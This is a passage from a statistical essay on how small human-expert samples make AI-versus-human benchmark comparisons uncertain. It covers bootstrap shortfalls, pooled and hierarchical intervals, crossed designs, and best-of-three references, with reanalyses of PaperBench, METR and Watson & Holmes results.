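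Researchers can keep failed attempts in the data as low scores by giving everyone the same time and scoring the results. *AppSci-Bench* and *RE-Bench* both do this, and METR turned the average human score on *RE-Bench* into a pass mark for agents. METR also filtered its short questions, dropping those that more than one baseliner failed. This removes questions that may have been faulty, but also some on which people differed most.

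### Contractors and maintainers

Kwa and colleagues also compared two groups of people on several real issues from one of METR's own code repositories. The repository's maintainers had already fixed the issues as part of their jobs. METR then gave the same issues to outside contractors from its pool of baseliners and had maintainers grade the results.

Four issues have times for both maintainers and contractors. A maintainer fixed an error caused by a missing folder in 5 minutes, while a contractor took 81. Another issue took a maintainer 20 minutes and a contractor 113, and the contractor's solution still needed changes before METR could use it. The other two took maintainers 5 minutes each and contractors 69 and 93 minutes, although the 69-minute attempt was on a slightly different version of the issue. Contractors took between 5 and 18 times as long as maintainers.

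These ratios can't show how much maintainers differ from each other, or how much contractors do, because each issue has only one time per group. If the log SD within each group were 0.5, a different maintainer and a different contractor could easily have produced a ratio of 8 or 32 instead of 16. Each ratio is therefore rough, but all four are large and point the same way, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

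Maintainers knew the code, whereas contractors sometimes had to find out what its tools were for. The gap between the two groups was also much larger than the usual difference between a fast and a slow programmer, so the choice of group matters more than the choice of contractor. METR found that the three AI models it tested on these issues succeeded about as often as the contractors' times would predict, and less often than the maintainers' times would predict. An agent that matches one group may be far behind the other.

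Maintainers also agreed with each other more than contractors did when scoring the same solutions, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.91 compared with 0.50 to 0.60. If contractors had graded the work, some of the apparent differences between experts would have come from disagreements between graders.

### Skill and luck

Differences between attempts come partly from lasting differences between people and partly from luck. One researcher may happen to try the right idea on the first day, or a scoring program may be generous to one answer. If skill and luck are independent, their variances add:

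total variance = variance from skill + variance from luck

When each person attempts a task only once, we can't separate differences in skill from luck. The *AppSci-Bench* spread of 0.13 could come entirely from skill, entirely from luck, or equally from both, with a standard deviation of about 0.09 each. Luck here includes how the simulated client behaved and, on most tasks, how the AI models that helped grade the work judged it.

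The split between skill and luck doesn't change the standard error of an average over different people with one attempt each, because only the total variance matters there. But it greatly affects what we can conclude about a particular expert. Take the invented expert who scored 0.70 when the average was 0.50. If the differences in scores are all skill, this person should score about 0.70 on an equivalent task. If they are all luck, the best prediction is 0.50, and if skill and luck account for equal shares of the variance, it is 0.60. The split also determines how much we would learn from a second attempt by the same person.

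Researchers can separate skill from luck by giving each person several different tasks and checking whether the same people do well on all of them. Repeating a single research task usually doesn't work, because the person already knows what worked the first time. Suppose that four people's scores differ from the average by +0.2, +0.1, −0.1 and −0.2 on one task, and by +0.1, +0.2, −0.2 and −0.1 on another. Multiplying each person's two differences gives 0.02 every time. Adding the four products and dividing by three (one less than the number of people) gives about 0.027, an estimate of the variance from skill. The total variance on each task is about 0.033, so skill accounts for roughly 80% of it. Four people are far too few for a reliable estimate, and the remaining 20% includes both luck and how well each person's expertise suits each task.

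The twelve programmers in the 1968 study each worked on two programs, so their results offer some evidence of lasting differences between them. Sackman and colleagues found that programmers who coded quickly also tended to debug quickly, and called the common factor "programming speed". But this factor was also associated with using the higher-level language, so it may partly reflect the choice of language.

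William Nichols of Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, who wrote "The end to the myth of individual programmer productivity", puts more weight on variation within each person. According to *Programmer Moneyball*, a brief account of the research on Slashdot, much of the apparent difference between programmers comes from a few very poor performers and from wide day-to-day variation in the same person's productivity. This evidence is second-hand, but it is a good reason not to judge someone's ability by a single afternoon's result. Daily variation should matter less in a research task that lasts a week or more, because good and bad days partly cancel out, though an unlucky choice of approach on the first day can still affect the whole attempt.

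## How is the uncertainty on the human side calculated?

The right calculation depends on whether the human figure covers one task or is an average over many, and on whether the same people attempted more than one task.

### One task

Suppose that *n* experts attempt a task and that their scores have mean *ȳ* and standard deviation *s*. The usual 95% interval for the mean of the whole population of experts is

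*ȳ* ± *t* × *s*/√*n*

The multiplier *t* comes from Student's t-distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom, which count the independent pieces of information about the spread. *Don't use the CLT in LLM evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) explains that the interval is exact when scores follow a normal distribution whose mean and variance are unknown. The table gives the interval's half-width, the distance from the mean to either end. The last column shows how often the interval would contain the true mean with the familiar multiplier of 1.96 instead of *t*.

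| Experts | Multiplier *t* | Half-width, in sample SDs | True coverage with 1.96 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12.7 | 9.0 | 70% |
| 3 | 4.3 | 2.5 | 81% |
| 5 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 88% |
| 10 | 2.3 | 0.7 | 92% |

With two experts, the sample SD has an 8% chance of being less than a tenth of the true SD, and the multiplier is large to allow for this.

The three invented experts from the first section scored 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70. The interval for their mean score covers the entire scale, from 0.00 to 1.00. The agent led them by 0.10, and with a multiplier of two, the interval for its lead was −0.15 to 0.35. A multiplier of about 3.4, which allows for the small human sample, widens that interval to −0.32 to 0.52.

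Intervals based on only two experts are even stranger. The two people who summarised customer calls in *AppSci-Bench* scored 0.45 and 0.74, so the interval for the average expert runs from −1.25 to 2.44, even though scores can only range from 0 to 1. The two who checked invoices both scored 0.99, so their interval has no width. Over many repeated studies, 95% of the intervals would contain the true average, but with two experts, some would be extremely wide and others far too narrow.

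A confidence interval can't be calculated from one expert's score alone. The sample variance is undefined because its formula divides the sum of squared deviations from the mean by *n* − 1, and both are zero. The score is some evidence about the average expert, but no evidence about how much experts' scores vary. Any error bar on it is based on a spread taken from another source.

Some tasks have only two outcomes, success and failure. If all three experts succeed, the standard formula for a proportion gives a standard error of zero, as if every expert were certain to succeed. The Wilson interval, an alternative for proportions, runs from 44% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues compared such methods on simulated right-or-wrong results, with samples as small as three. Intervals from the standard formula and the bootstrap contained the true value much less often than they should, while the Wilson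 interval did well. They also tried t-intervals for the difference between two success rates and found them too wide to be useful at the smallest sizes. That criticism is fair, but two or three results contain very little information about spread, so a narrower interval has to use information from outside those results.

### Why the bootstrap doesn't help

The bootstrap seems to avoid the formulas. A researcher resamples the observed scores thousands of times and estimates the sampling error from the variation among the resampled means.

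With two experts who scored *a* and *b*, a bootstrap resample contains *a* twice, *b* twice, or one of each. Its mean is therefore *a* with probability 1/4, *b* with probability 1/4, or their midpoint with probability 1/2. If the scores differ by *d*, the variance of this mean is *d*²/8. The usual unbiased estimate, *s*²/*n*, is *d*²/4, so the bootstrap variance is half as large as it should be, however many resamples the computer draws.

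With *n* experts, the bootstrap variance is (*n* − 1)/*n* times the usual estimate, so it is two thirds of that estimate with three experts and nine tenths with ten. It is smaller because the bootstrap treats the observed scores as the whole population. It measures their deviations from their own mean and does not correct for the fact that they tend to lie closer to that mean than to the true one.

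The most common bootstrap interval, which keeps the middle 95% of the resampled means, does even worse. With three experts, a resample consists entirely of the lowest score 1/27 of the time, or 3.7%, and entirely of the highest score equally often. That is more than the 2.5% the interval cuts off at each end, so the interval runs from the lowest score to the highest. For the invented experts, that is 0.30 to 0.70, less than half the width of the t-interval. If scores are symmetric around the true mean, all three experts fall on the same side of it 25% of the time, so the supposed 95% interval covers the true mean only 75% of the time. With two experts, coverage drops to 50%.

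Adding tasks doesn't correct the bootstrap's underestimate of uncertainty if the researcher resamples experts separately within each task. Hesterberg (2014), in *What Teachers Should Know about the Bootstrap*, describes a survey of welfare cheating that staff at the UK's Department of Work and Pensions wanted to bootstrap. The survey had two subjects in each subgroup, so the bootstrap standard error would have been too small by a factor of √½, regardless of the total number of subjects. A benchmark with two experts per task has the same structure. When every task has *n* experts, multiplying the resampled human variance by *n*/(*n* − 1) corrects its average size, but the estimate remains unstable. For the very smallest samples, Hesterberg suggests that extra assumptions may work better than a bootstrap.

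### Borrowing information about the spread

One useful assumption is that experts differ by about the same amount on every task. The researcher can then pool the sample variances, giving more weight to tasks with more people:

pooled variance = Σ(*n*ₜ − 1)*s*ₜ² ÷ Σ(*n*ₜ − 1)

Here *n*ₜ is the number of experts on task *t* and *s*ₜ is the SD of their scores. Estimating each task's mean uses one degree of freedom, so 24 attempts over eight tasks leave 16, and the multiplier falls to 2.12. The half-width for a task with three experts is now 1.2 pooled SDs instead of 2.5 sample SDs, and for a task with two experts it is 1.5 instead of 9.0.

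In *AppSci-Bench*, the seven pairs give a pooled SD of 0.13 with seven degrees of freedom. Using this SD narrows the interval for customer calls from (−1.25, 2.44) to (0.37, 0.82), which is wide but usable. The same calculation for invoices gives (0.77, 1.21). No one can score 1.21, so the equal-spread assumption clearly fails here.

Pooling the tasks' variances can give a good standard error for the whole benchmark even when experts' scores vary more on some tasks than on others, though the standard errors for individual tasks may be misleading. If every task has the same number of experts, the sampling variance of the overall human average depends only on the mean of the tasks' variances, which is what pooling estimates.

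For completion times, equal spread is far more plausible on a log scale. For the times of 1, 2 and 8 hours in the previous section, an ordinary t-interval for the mean runs from about −6 to 13 hours. If we take logarithms first and then convert back, the interval for the geometric mean runs from 11 minutes to 35 hours. That is still too wide to be much use, but it no longer includes impossible negative times. If eight such tasks had a pooled log SD of 0.5, the interval for this task would be 1.4 to 4.6 hours.

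Ratios, such as the human's computing time divided by the agent's, also belong on a log scale, where twice as fast and half as fast are equally far from equality. The choice of scale can change the conclusion, so a researcher who makes it after seeing both results can choose which conclusion to report. Hesterberg gives a medical example in which people with high blood pressure were about 2.1 times as likely to develop heart disease. A symmetric interval calculated on the ratio ran from 0.89 to 3.31, which includes 1, the value for no difference. An interval calculated on the log scale and converted back to a ratio ran from 1.25 to 3.51, which excludes 1.

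### A hierarchical model and its prior

Treating every task's spread as unrelated to the others wastes information, and treating them all as equal is too strict. A Bayesian hierarchical model makes a compromise. A simple version is

score of expert *i* on task *t* ~ Normal(*μ*ₜ, *σ*ₜ²)

log *σ*ₜ ~ Normal(log *σ*₀, *ω*²)

Each task has its own mean *μ*ₜ and spread *σ*ₜ. The spreads cluster around a typical value *σ*₀, and the parameter *ω* controls how much they vary from task to task. If *ω* is zero, all tasks share one spread, as in the pooled calculation above. If it is very large, each task's spread is estimated almost entirely from that task's own scores. The researcher chooses prior distributions for the unknown quantities, and the computer combines them with the scores to estimate those quantities.

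With eight tasks and three experts each, the scores contain reasonable information about *σ*₀ but very little about *ω*, so the result depends partly on the prior. A closely related model makes the dependence easy to calculate. Suppose that outside evidence about the spread is worth *ν*₀ degrees of freedom and suggests an SD of *s*₀. The model then uses the variance

(*ν*₀*s*₀² + (*n* − 1)*s*²) ÷ (*ν*₀ + *n* − 1)

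and a t-multiplier with *ν*₀ + *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. The next table gives the half-width of the 95% interval for one task when the prior is worth four degrees of freedom and the experts' sample SD is 0.20.

| Experts | Prior suggests an SD of 0.13 | Prior suggests an SD of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no sample SD) | ±0.36 | ±0.83 |
| 3 | ±0.22 | ±0.38 |
| 10 | ±0.12 | ±0.16 |

With one expert, the width of the interval depends entirely on the prior. With three experts, a sceptical prior still gives an interval 1.7 times as wide as an optimistic prior does for the same scores. A study that uses such a model should therefore report its result under at least two defensible priors.

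Bowyer and colleagues tested a hierarchical model on simulated benchmarks in which several questions share a passage of text. Some passages are easier than others, so answers within a passage resemble each other. Of the methods they compared, only the hierarchical Bayesian one had the right coverage at every sample size, including ten questions on two passages. The same mathematics applies when each person gives several answers, as in *SciPivot*, with people in place of passages.

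This success was partly due to the simulated data coming from the same prior that the analysis assumed. Bowyer and colleagues therefore repeated their experiments with mismatched priors. The simplest Bayesian intervals often became too wide with small samples, but their coverage generally stayed at least as good as that of the standard formula. This is encouraging for success rates, where a uniform prior from 0 to 1 is a natural starting point, but there is no equally natural prior for how much AI researchers differ.

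### The average over many tasks

Most headline claims are about an agent's average lead over all the tasks in a benchmark. Let *d*ₜ be the agent's average score on task *t* minus the human average. We can split it into four parts:

*d*ₜ = *δ* + *b*ₜ + *a*ₜ − *h*ₜ

Here *δ* is the average lead over all tasks of this kind, and *b*ₜ is the amount by which the agent's true lead on this task differs from *δ*. The term *a*ₜ is the error from luck in the agent's runs, and *h*ₜ is the human sampling error.

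Across tasks, *b*ₜ has variance *τ*². If single agent runs have variance *σ*ₐ² and the agent makes *k* runs per task, *a*ₜ has variance *σ*ₐ²/*k*. Similarly, with *n* experts whose scores have variance *σ*ₕ², *h*ₜ has variance *σ*ₕ²/*n*. When the three are independent of each other and from task to task, their variances add, and averaging over *T* tasks divides the total by *T*:

variance of the average lead = (*τ*² + *σ*ₐ²/*k* + *σ*ₕ²/*n*) ÷ *T*

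An example comparison has eight tasks, with six agent runs and three experts on each. The standard deviation is 0.15 for the true leads across tasks, 0.15 for agent runs on the same task and 0.20 for experts on the same task. The standard error of the average lead is then 0.070. Differences between tasks account for 57% of the squared standard error, differences between experts for 34% and differences between agent runs for 9%.

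Only some claims need all three terms. Fixed-task inference covers only the tasks in the benchmark, which would stay the same if the study were repeated, so *τ*² drops out. Random-task inference keeps *τ*² because it treats the tasks as a sample from a wider population, such as all research-engineering problems of this kind.

| The claim is about | Sources of error counted | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
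| Similar tasks and experts in general | Tasks, agent runs, experts | 0.070 |
| These eight tasks and experts in general | Agent runs, experts | 0.046 |
| These eight tasks and these 24 human attempts | Agent runs | 0.022 |

Rerunning the agent on the same tasks while keeping the human scores fixed gives the value in the bottom row. That value would be less than a third of the correct one for a claim about similar tasks and experts in general.

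For an average over tasks, a calculation that holds the human scores fixed still includes the human error if the researcher resamples whole tasks. For example, if the agent's leads on eight tasks are 0.30, −0.10, 0.15, 0.05, 0.40, −0.05, 0.20 and −0.15, their mean is 0.10 and their SD is 0.196, so the standard error is 0.196/√8, or 0.069. This is almost the same as the 0.070 from the full formula, even though the calculation didn't use the individual human scores.

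Resampling whole tasks, each with its human scores attached, reproduces the variation in leads that comes from chance differences in those scores. A task that happened to get three strong experts has an unusually low lead, and one with three weak experts has an unusually high one. The expected sample variance of the leads is therefore *τ*² + *σ*ₐ²/*k* + *σ*ₕ²/*n*, where the last term is the human contribution. *TasteVal* resampled tasks as well as agent runs, so its interval reflects more of the human error than its fixed human scores would suggest.

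If the researcher also resamples the experts within each task, the noise from the experts is counted twice, and the interval tends to be too wide. The shortfall described earlier also applies to resampling tasks, but it is milder. With eight tasks, the bootstrap variance is seven eighths of what it should be. A simple alternative is a t-interval with seven degrees of freedom (multiplier 2.36), which runs from −0.06 to 0.26 for the eight leads above.

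One expert per task is enough for a random-task interval of this kind, because it needs only one lead from each task. A fixed-task interval, which supports a claim about these eight tasks, needs two or more experts on at least some of them, so that the researcher can estimate *σ*ₕ² by pooling. With only one expert per task, the scatter of the leads mixes real differences between tasks with human luck, and the researcher can't separate the two from the leads alone.

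### When the same people do every task

Resampling tasks captures the human error only if that error is independent from task to task. In a crossed design, the same *m* people attempt all *T* tasks. If the group happens to be strong, the human average is too high on every task. This lowers all the agent's leads together, so their spread across tasks does not reveal the error.

Split the variance between experts into lasting skill, *σ*ₛ², and everything else, *σ*ₑ², which includes luck and how well a task suits a person. The variance of the average lead becomes

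(*τ*² + *σ*ₐ²/*k* + *σ*ₑ²/*m*) ÷ *T* + *σ*ₛ²/*m*

The skill term shrinks as people are added, but not as tasks are added. In the example above, suppose that skill accounts for half of the variance between experts, and that the same three people do all eight tasks. There are still 24 human attempts, but the standard error rises from 0.070 to 0.104. If those three people did 80 tasks, it would be 0.084, compared with 0.022 if each task had its own three experts. Resampling whole tasks would give 0.020 when the same three people do all 80 tasks, about a quarter of the true standard error.

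When every person attempts every task, the researcher can include the skill term by averaging each person's scores over all the tasks, taking the SD of those *m* averages, and dividing it by √*m*. The result is the standard error of the human average on these tasks, including both skill and luck. For a claim about similar tasks, the researcher adds the square of this standard error to the squared standard error from the scatter of the leads. This counts *σ*ₑ²/(*mT*) twice, a small excess that can be subtracted. The skill part has only *m* − 1 degrees of freedom, however many tasks there are.

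Many studies fall between the two extremes, and each person does some of the tasks. *The pigeonhole bootstrap* (Owen, 2007) derives the variance of an average for any such pattern. If *N* scores come from people who contributed *n*₁, *n*₂ and so on, the skill term is *σ*ₛ² divided by an effective number of people, *N*²/Σ*n*ⱼ². This equals the actual number of people when everyone does the same amount and is smaller otherwise. Thirteen people judging 248 cases can therefore provide as little information as five if one of them judged 100.

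The same arithmetic has a large effect in the Netflix film ratings that Owen worked with. The data contain over 100 million ratings, but a few films have a very large number each. For generalising to other films, the ratings carry about as much information as 1,800 equally popular films would. A bootstrap that treats each rating as independent therefore seriously understates the uncertainty.

Owen's alternative resamples people and items separately, then keeps each chosen person's scores on the chosen items. In an example from *Regression Analysis of Proportion Outcomes with Random Effects* (2018), a resample that includes one participant twice and one word three times contains that participant's response to that word six times. The method is not exact, and Owen cites McCullagh's proof that no bootstrap can be exact for crossed data.

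In large tables, a bootstrap that resamples both people and items overestimates the uncertainty, because it overstates the variance that comes from neither people nor items. If that were the only source of variation, the estimated variance would be about three times its correct size, or about seven times with three crossed factors, according to *Bootstrapping data arrays of arbitrary order* (2011). With small groups of experts, the estimate can instead be too low. When three people all do every task, the variance due to skill comes out at two thirds of its correct size on average, for the same reason as in the ordinary bootstrap. If skill is the largest source of error, the interval will be too narrow.

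### Radiologists and words

Radiologists have long run crossed studies of this kind, called multi-reader multi-case studies. Several radiologists (the readers) each examine the same scans using two methods, for instance with and without software assistance. *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies* describes a standard analysis, the Obuchowski–Rockette model. It splits each reader's accuracy with each method into an average, an effect of the method, an effect of the reader, and an effect of how well the method suits that reader. The remaining errors are correlated because all the readers examined scans from the same patients.

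The researcher has to decide whether the conclusion should apply to other readers, other cases, or both. The researcher can treat both readers and cases as random samples from wider populations or hold one of the two fixed, and each choice has its own formula. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, a 2026 study, treats both as random, so its conclusion is meant to apply to other radiologists and other patients.

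In these radiology studies, the same radiologists use both methods, so an unusually skilled group raises both accuracies, and most of that effect cancels in the difference between them. When an agent competes against people, the experts appear on only one side and their skill doesn't cancel, so the comparison may need more people than a radiology study of similar size.

Psychologists had a related argument about words. A typical experiment might test whether participants respond faster to 20 nouns than to 20 verbs. In 1973 Herbert Clark argued that researchers' statistical tests let them generalise to other people but not to other words. A few unusually easy nouns could produce a statistically significant difference that another set of nouns would not. *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy* notes that Coleman had raised the problem in 1964. In *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*,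 Forster and Dickinson (1976) simulated such experiments and found that, in extreme cases, tests that ignored one source of variation gave false positives at least ten times as often as intended.

Clark's remedy combines two tests. One, *F*₁, treats people as the sample, and the other, *F*₂, treats words as the sample. Their combination is called min *F*′:

1/min *F*′ = 1/*F*₁ + 1/*F*₂

Each *F* is a squared effect divided by its squared standard error, so adding the reciprocals amounts to adding the two squared standard errors. This is the calculation suggested above for crossed designs, and it has the same small double count. Many psychologists now fit one multilevel model instead, which estimates both kinds of variation together. In *Statistics in Psycholinguistics*, Baayen recommends this over separate tests by person and by word.

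Critics replied that words are often not a random sample. Raaijmakers and colleagues, as summarised by Schuurman (2011), argue that researchers usually match their two sets of words for properties such as difficulty. Careful matching greatly reduces the error caused by differences between individual words, so the test that generalises only over people is enough.

Both sides of this dispute are relevant to AI benchmarks. Agents and experts attempt the same tasks, so the matching is perfect, and a task that is hard for everyone doesn't bias the comparison. Only variation in the size of the agent's lead across tasks, measured by *τ*², matters. But that variation can be large, since an agent may be far ahead on one kind of problem and behind on another. Benchmark designers also choose tasks deliberately, often because they are easy to score automatically, so random-task inference applies at most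 to other tasks the same designers might have chosen. A fixed-task conclusion is narrower but easier to defend, and it still has to include the uncertainty about experts.

### Five students and 37 questions

*Watson & Holmes*, a detective-puzzle benchmark, is unusual in resampling the people as well as the questions and the model's runs. The design is fully crossed, since five computer science undergraduates at University College London each solved the same eleven scored cases, which contained 37 questions. Their average scores were 0.89, 1.29, 1.55, 1.61 and 1.80, with a mean of 1.43. OpenAI's GPT-5 averaged 2.10 over five runs, and GPT-4.1 averaged 1.45.

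Leelawat and Griffin converted these scores into percentiles by assuming human scores follow a normal distribution. They then bootstrapped each source of uncertainty alone and all three together.

| What they resampled | GPT-5 (estimate: 98th percentile) | GPT-4.1 (estimate: 53rd percentile) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 93–100 | 1–82 |
| Questions | 90–100 | 34–71 |
| Model runs | 96–98 | 45–61 |
| All three | 86–100 | 0–91 |

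Leelawat and Griffin conclude that people and questions contribute about equally to the uncertainty and that runs contribute less. This is reasonable for GPT-5, although percentiles near 100 can't vary much. For GPT-4.1, which is in the middle of the scale, people contribute by far the most. Resampling them alone gives an interval 81 points wide, compared with 37 for questions and 16 for runs.

The interval is so wide because both the mean and the SD of the human scores come from the same five people. For example, a resample could contain the two best students twice each and the middle student once. Its high mean and very small SD would put GPT-4.1 at about the 2nd percentile instead of the 53rd.

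If anything, the intervals are too narrow. Hesterberg shows that, with five observations, this type of bootstrap interval for a mean misses the true value about 15% of the time instead of the intended 5%. Leelawat and Griffin's percentiles match an SD calculated by dividing by five instead of four, which makes the students look slightly more alike than the usual estimate would. The researchers also resampled the 37 questions as if each were independent, although each case supplied two to five of them. A player who works out what happened in a case will probably answer several of its questions correctly, so resampling the eleven cases would have been safer.

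Allowing for the small sample also changes the percentile. If we assume normal scores and include the uncertainty in both the mean and the SD, a sixth student from the same population would have about a 92% chance of scoring below GPT-5. That would place the model in roughly the top 8% of such students, rather than the top 2%.

The evidence that GPT-5 beats the average student, by 0.67, is stronger. The five students' averages have an SD of 0.35, so the human mean has a standard error of 0.16. Leelawat and Griffin put the standard error due to the choice of questions at 0.15 for a model's own score, which is a rough substitute for the error in the lead. Together these give an interval of about 0.2 to 1.1, which excludes zero. More detective cases would narrow it somewhat, but if most of the difference between the students is lasting skill, having only five of them would leave the human mean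 uncertain by about 0.4 either way, even with unlimited cases.

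## What changes when the reference is the best expert, or a pass mark set from a few?

The calculations so far are for averages. Some studies use a different human reference, such as the best attempt at each task (*PaperBench* and *TasteVal*) or a pass mark calculated from human scores and applied to every agent run. A small human sample affects these references in other ways.

### The best score depends on the number of attempts

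The average score of three experts estimates the same quantity as the average score of thirty, though less precisely. The best score, however, tends to rise as more experts are added, because each extra person might beat the current best.

With two experts, the better score lies half their difference above their midpoint. If scores follow a normal distribution, the two differ by 1.13 standard deviations (SDs) on average, so the better score averages 0.56 SDs above the population mean. The table extends this to larger groups, and every SD in it refers to the spread of individual experts' scores.

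| Attempts | Expected best, above the mean | SD of the best | Standard error of the mean | Average percentile of the best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 67th |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.58 | 75th |
| 8 | 1.42 | 0.61 | 0.35 | 89th |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.53 | 0.22 | 95th |

The pairs of scores in *AppSci-Bench* gave an expert spread of about 0.13. With that spread, the best of two experts would average 0.07 above the mean, and the best of eight 0.19 above it. Recruiting eight people instead of two would therefore raise the reference by more than a tenth of the scale, even though the experts were no better. A "best human" score means little unless we know how many people tried. If the number of attempts varies from task to task, the reference is also stricter on some tasks than on others.

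The percentiles in the last column hold for any continuous distribution, not just the normal one. Suppose an agent performs exactly like a randomly chosen expert. Against three experts, each of the four is equally likely to come first, so the agent beats the best of the three only a quarter of the time. Over many tasks it would trail the best of three by 0.85 SDs on average, and a reader could easily conclude that it performs worse than experts.

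The best score of three experts is also noisier than their mean score, with an SD of 0.75 instead of 0.58, and adding experts reduces its noise more slowly. In 95% of samples, the best of three experts falls between the 29th and 99th percentiles of the population. In one sample in eight, the "best human" score is below the population median because all three experts are.

The bootstrap is even less suitable for the best score than it was for averages. A resample of three scores includes the top one 70% of the time and can never include a higher one, so the interval leaves out the possibility that three other experts would have set a higher best. A better method is to pool the expert spread over several tasks and multiply it by 0.75. This requires all the individual scores, so readers can't do it when a paper reports only the best ones.

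The figure of 0.85 doesn't depend much on the assumption that scores are normally distributed. It would be 0.87 if scores were spread evenly over a range, and 0.83 if they followed an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail. It can't exceed 0.89 under any distribution. The distribution matters more with eight experts, where the figure is 1.35 for evenly spread scores and 1.72 for exponential ones.

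For completion times, the best attempt is the fastest. If the log SD is 0.5, the fastest of three experts typically takes about two thirds of the usual time. To check whether this kind of choice affected METR's results, Kwa and colleagues rated each task by its fastest successful time, and then by its slowest. They report that their results were largely robust to these and other changes. This makes sense for the trend in time horizons, because shortening every task by the same fraction shortens each model's horizon by that fraction but leaves the doubling time unchanged.

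### The best of three in *PaperBench*

*PaperBench* shows how much a best-of-three reference can affect a comparison, although newer models have overtaken the ones it tested in 2025.

Eight people made three attempts at each of four machine-learning papers. Starace and colleagues screened these people by CV and a technical test, then assigned them to the papers they felt most confident about replicating. That was a sensible way to find suitable people, but the sample therefore represents researchers who think they can replicate a particular paper, and they would probably do better than machine-learning PhDs in general.

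Only the leading attempt on each of the four papers continued after the first week. One of these ended at 24 hours, so the 48-hour comparison (41.4% for people, 26.6% for o1) covers the other three papers.

The model's figure appears to be an average, because its error bars show the standard error over three repeats. The comparison therefore sets the best of three people against the average of three agent runs.

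We can estimate how much o1 would have gained from the same treatment, because the paper lists its individual scores from shorter, 12-hour runs.

| Paper | o1's three scores (%) | Mean | Best |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-in-one simulation-based inference | 22.0, 4.3, 18.2 | 14.8 | 22.0 |
| Unsupervised reinforcement learning (FRE) | 29.0, 37.3, 27.6 | 31.3 | 37.3 |
| Stay on topic with classifier-free guidance | 13.2, 17.6, 10.9 | 13.9 | 17.6 |
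| Average | | 20.0 | 25.6 |

Taking the best run on each paper adds 5.6 points. The pooled SD of these runs is 6.5 points, so the formula predicts almost the same gain (0.85 × 6.5 ≈ 5.5). If taking the best run added as much to the 36-hour runs in the headline comparison, o1's score would rise to about 32%, and the gap would shrink from 15 points to 9.

The human side is harder to analyse. The paper's tables list each agent run but give the human results only as best-of-three averages, so any estimate of the selection effect is hypothetical. We can still work out how large the expert spread would have to be for selection to explain the whole gap:

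14.8 ÷ 0.846 ≈ 17.5 points

If scores from individual attempts at the same paper had an SD of 17.5 points, we would expect the best of three to be 14.8 points above the average. The average participant would then have scored about 26.6%, the same as o1.

An SD of 17.5 points is possible. The estimate from *AppSci-Bench* was 13 points, with a plausible range of about 9 to 27, though that test used different tasks and scoring. With an SD of 13, selection would account for 11 of the 14.8 points, and the average participant would have scored about 30%. That estimate has a standard error of about 5.6 points (0.75 × 13/√3), so the range within two standard errors is 19% to 42%. The true range is wider because some people worked on more than one paper. On these assumptions, we can't tell from the study whether o1 scored below the average participant.

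The evidence that o1 scored below a typical best-of-three result is stronger. On the same assumptions, and including the noise in o1's own runs, the interval for the 14.8-point gap is about 3 to 27 points. This comparison is also closer to what Starace and colleagues claimed, since they stated that their human baseline was the best of three attempts.

The human score came from the person who led after a week, but these estimates treat it as the best of three 48-hour attempts. Someone else might have overtaken the leader with more time, and when the ranking can change, selection contributes less to the final score. For normally distributed scores, the expected advantage is 0.85 SDs times the correlation between scores at selection and at the end. With a correlation of 0.7, it would be 0.59 SDs, and the expert spread would have to be 25 points to explain the whole gap. That is less plausible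 than 17.5, so the extension rule gives us some reason to think that o1 was behind the average participant too.

But the rule also left the other two people on each paper with no later scores, so nobody can calculate what the average participant achieved after 48 hours, even with all the data. For future studies, I think it would be better to give extra time to one randomly chosen participant as well as the leader. This costs more, but the randomly chosen participants' scores would give an unbiased estimate of the later average.

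The choice of reference also affects when people overtake the agent. In the published comparison, o1 led in the early hours and people pulled ahead after 24 hours. The average participant would have overtaken o1 later than the best participant did, if at all.

### Newer agents against the same people

Developers still use the 2025 human scores to judge new agents. Two recent comparisons use *PaperBench Code-Dev*, a cheaper version of the test in which an AI judge reads the code without running it. On this version, the best-of-three human score for the same three papers is 72.4%.

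*DeepCode* (2025) reports that its agent, also called DeepCode, averaged 75.9 ± 4.5 over three runs per paper, and concludes that the agent exceeds the best attempt from a human expert. The lead is 3.5 points, smaller than the margin on the agent's own score. If that margin is a standard error and the human SD on this measure is again 13 points, the combined standard error is about 7 points. The agent could then be anywhere from 11 points behind a typical best-of-three score to 18 points ahead.

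The same numbers give more support to the weaker claim that the agent beats the average participant. Subtracting the expected advantage of 11 points leaves an average human score of about 61%, so the agent's lead would be around 14 points, with an interval from about 0 to 29. A best-of-three reference is harder to beat than an average one, so an agent that roughly ties with it is probably better than the average person in the sample.

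That applies only to writing code that looks correct. The human participants attempted the full task, which also gave credit for running the experiments and matching the original results. They must have spent some of their time on work that earns no credit in the code-only version, which favours the agents.

*DeepRepro* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an agent using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 beat the same human reference by 5.4 points. Its separate table of scores, apparently judged by GPT-4.1-mini, gives the agent an average of 76.2% on the three papers, a lead of only 3.8 points. The 5.4-point lead presumably comes from o3-mini, the judge that Starace and colleagues used, which makes it the fairer comparison. The choice of judge seems to change the result by 1.6 points, a sizeable fraction of the lead.

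Both agents scored above the human reference, but both comparisons rely on the same few people, so they aren't independent evidence that agents have overtaken experts. If those people happened to score below a typical best of three, both agents benefited from the same luck, and so will any later agent compared with the 72.4% figure.

### Reasons to use the best attempt

A good argument for a best-of-*n* reference is that it protects the comparison from people who weren't suited to the task or didn't try very hard. Suppose three experts would have scored 0.30, 0.50 and 0.70, but the weakest lost interest and scored 0.05. The mean falls from 0.50 to 0.42, while the best score is still 0.70. An agent that scores 0.45 would then beat the mean only because one person gave up.

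METR's data suggest this is a real problem. Kwa and colleagues calculated a time horizon for their human baseliners using the same method as for the models. The result was about 1.5 hours, although one might expect about eight, the most that METR paid for. Kwa and colleagues consider this result artificially low because of the payment scheme described earlier. An agent could exceed a human average like this without being as capable as a motivated professional.

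The protection is only partial. If the pay encourages everybody to rush, the best attempt will suffer too. The best attempt also partly reflects luck, so it may not come from the best expert. The best of three scores is, on average, about 0.85 SDs above the mean, but if skill accounts for half of the variance between attempts, the person who got it is expected to score only about 0.42 SDs above the mean on an equivalent task.

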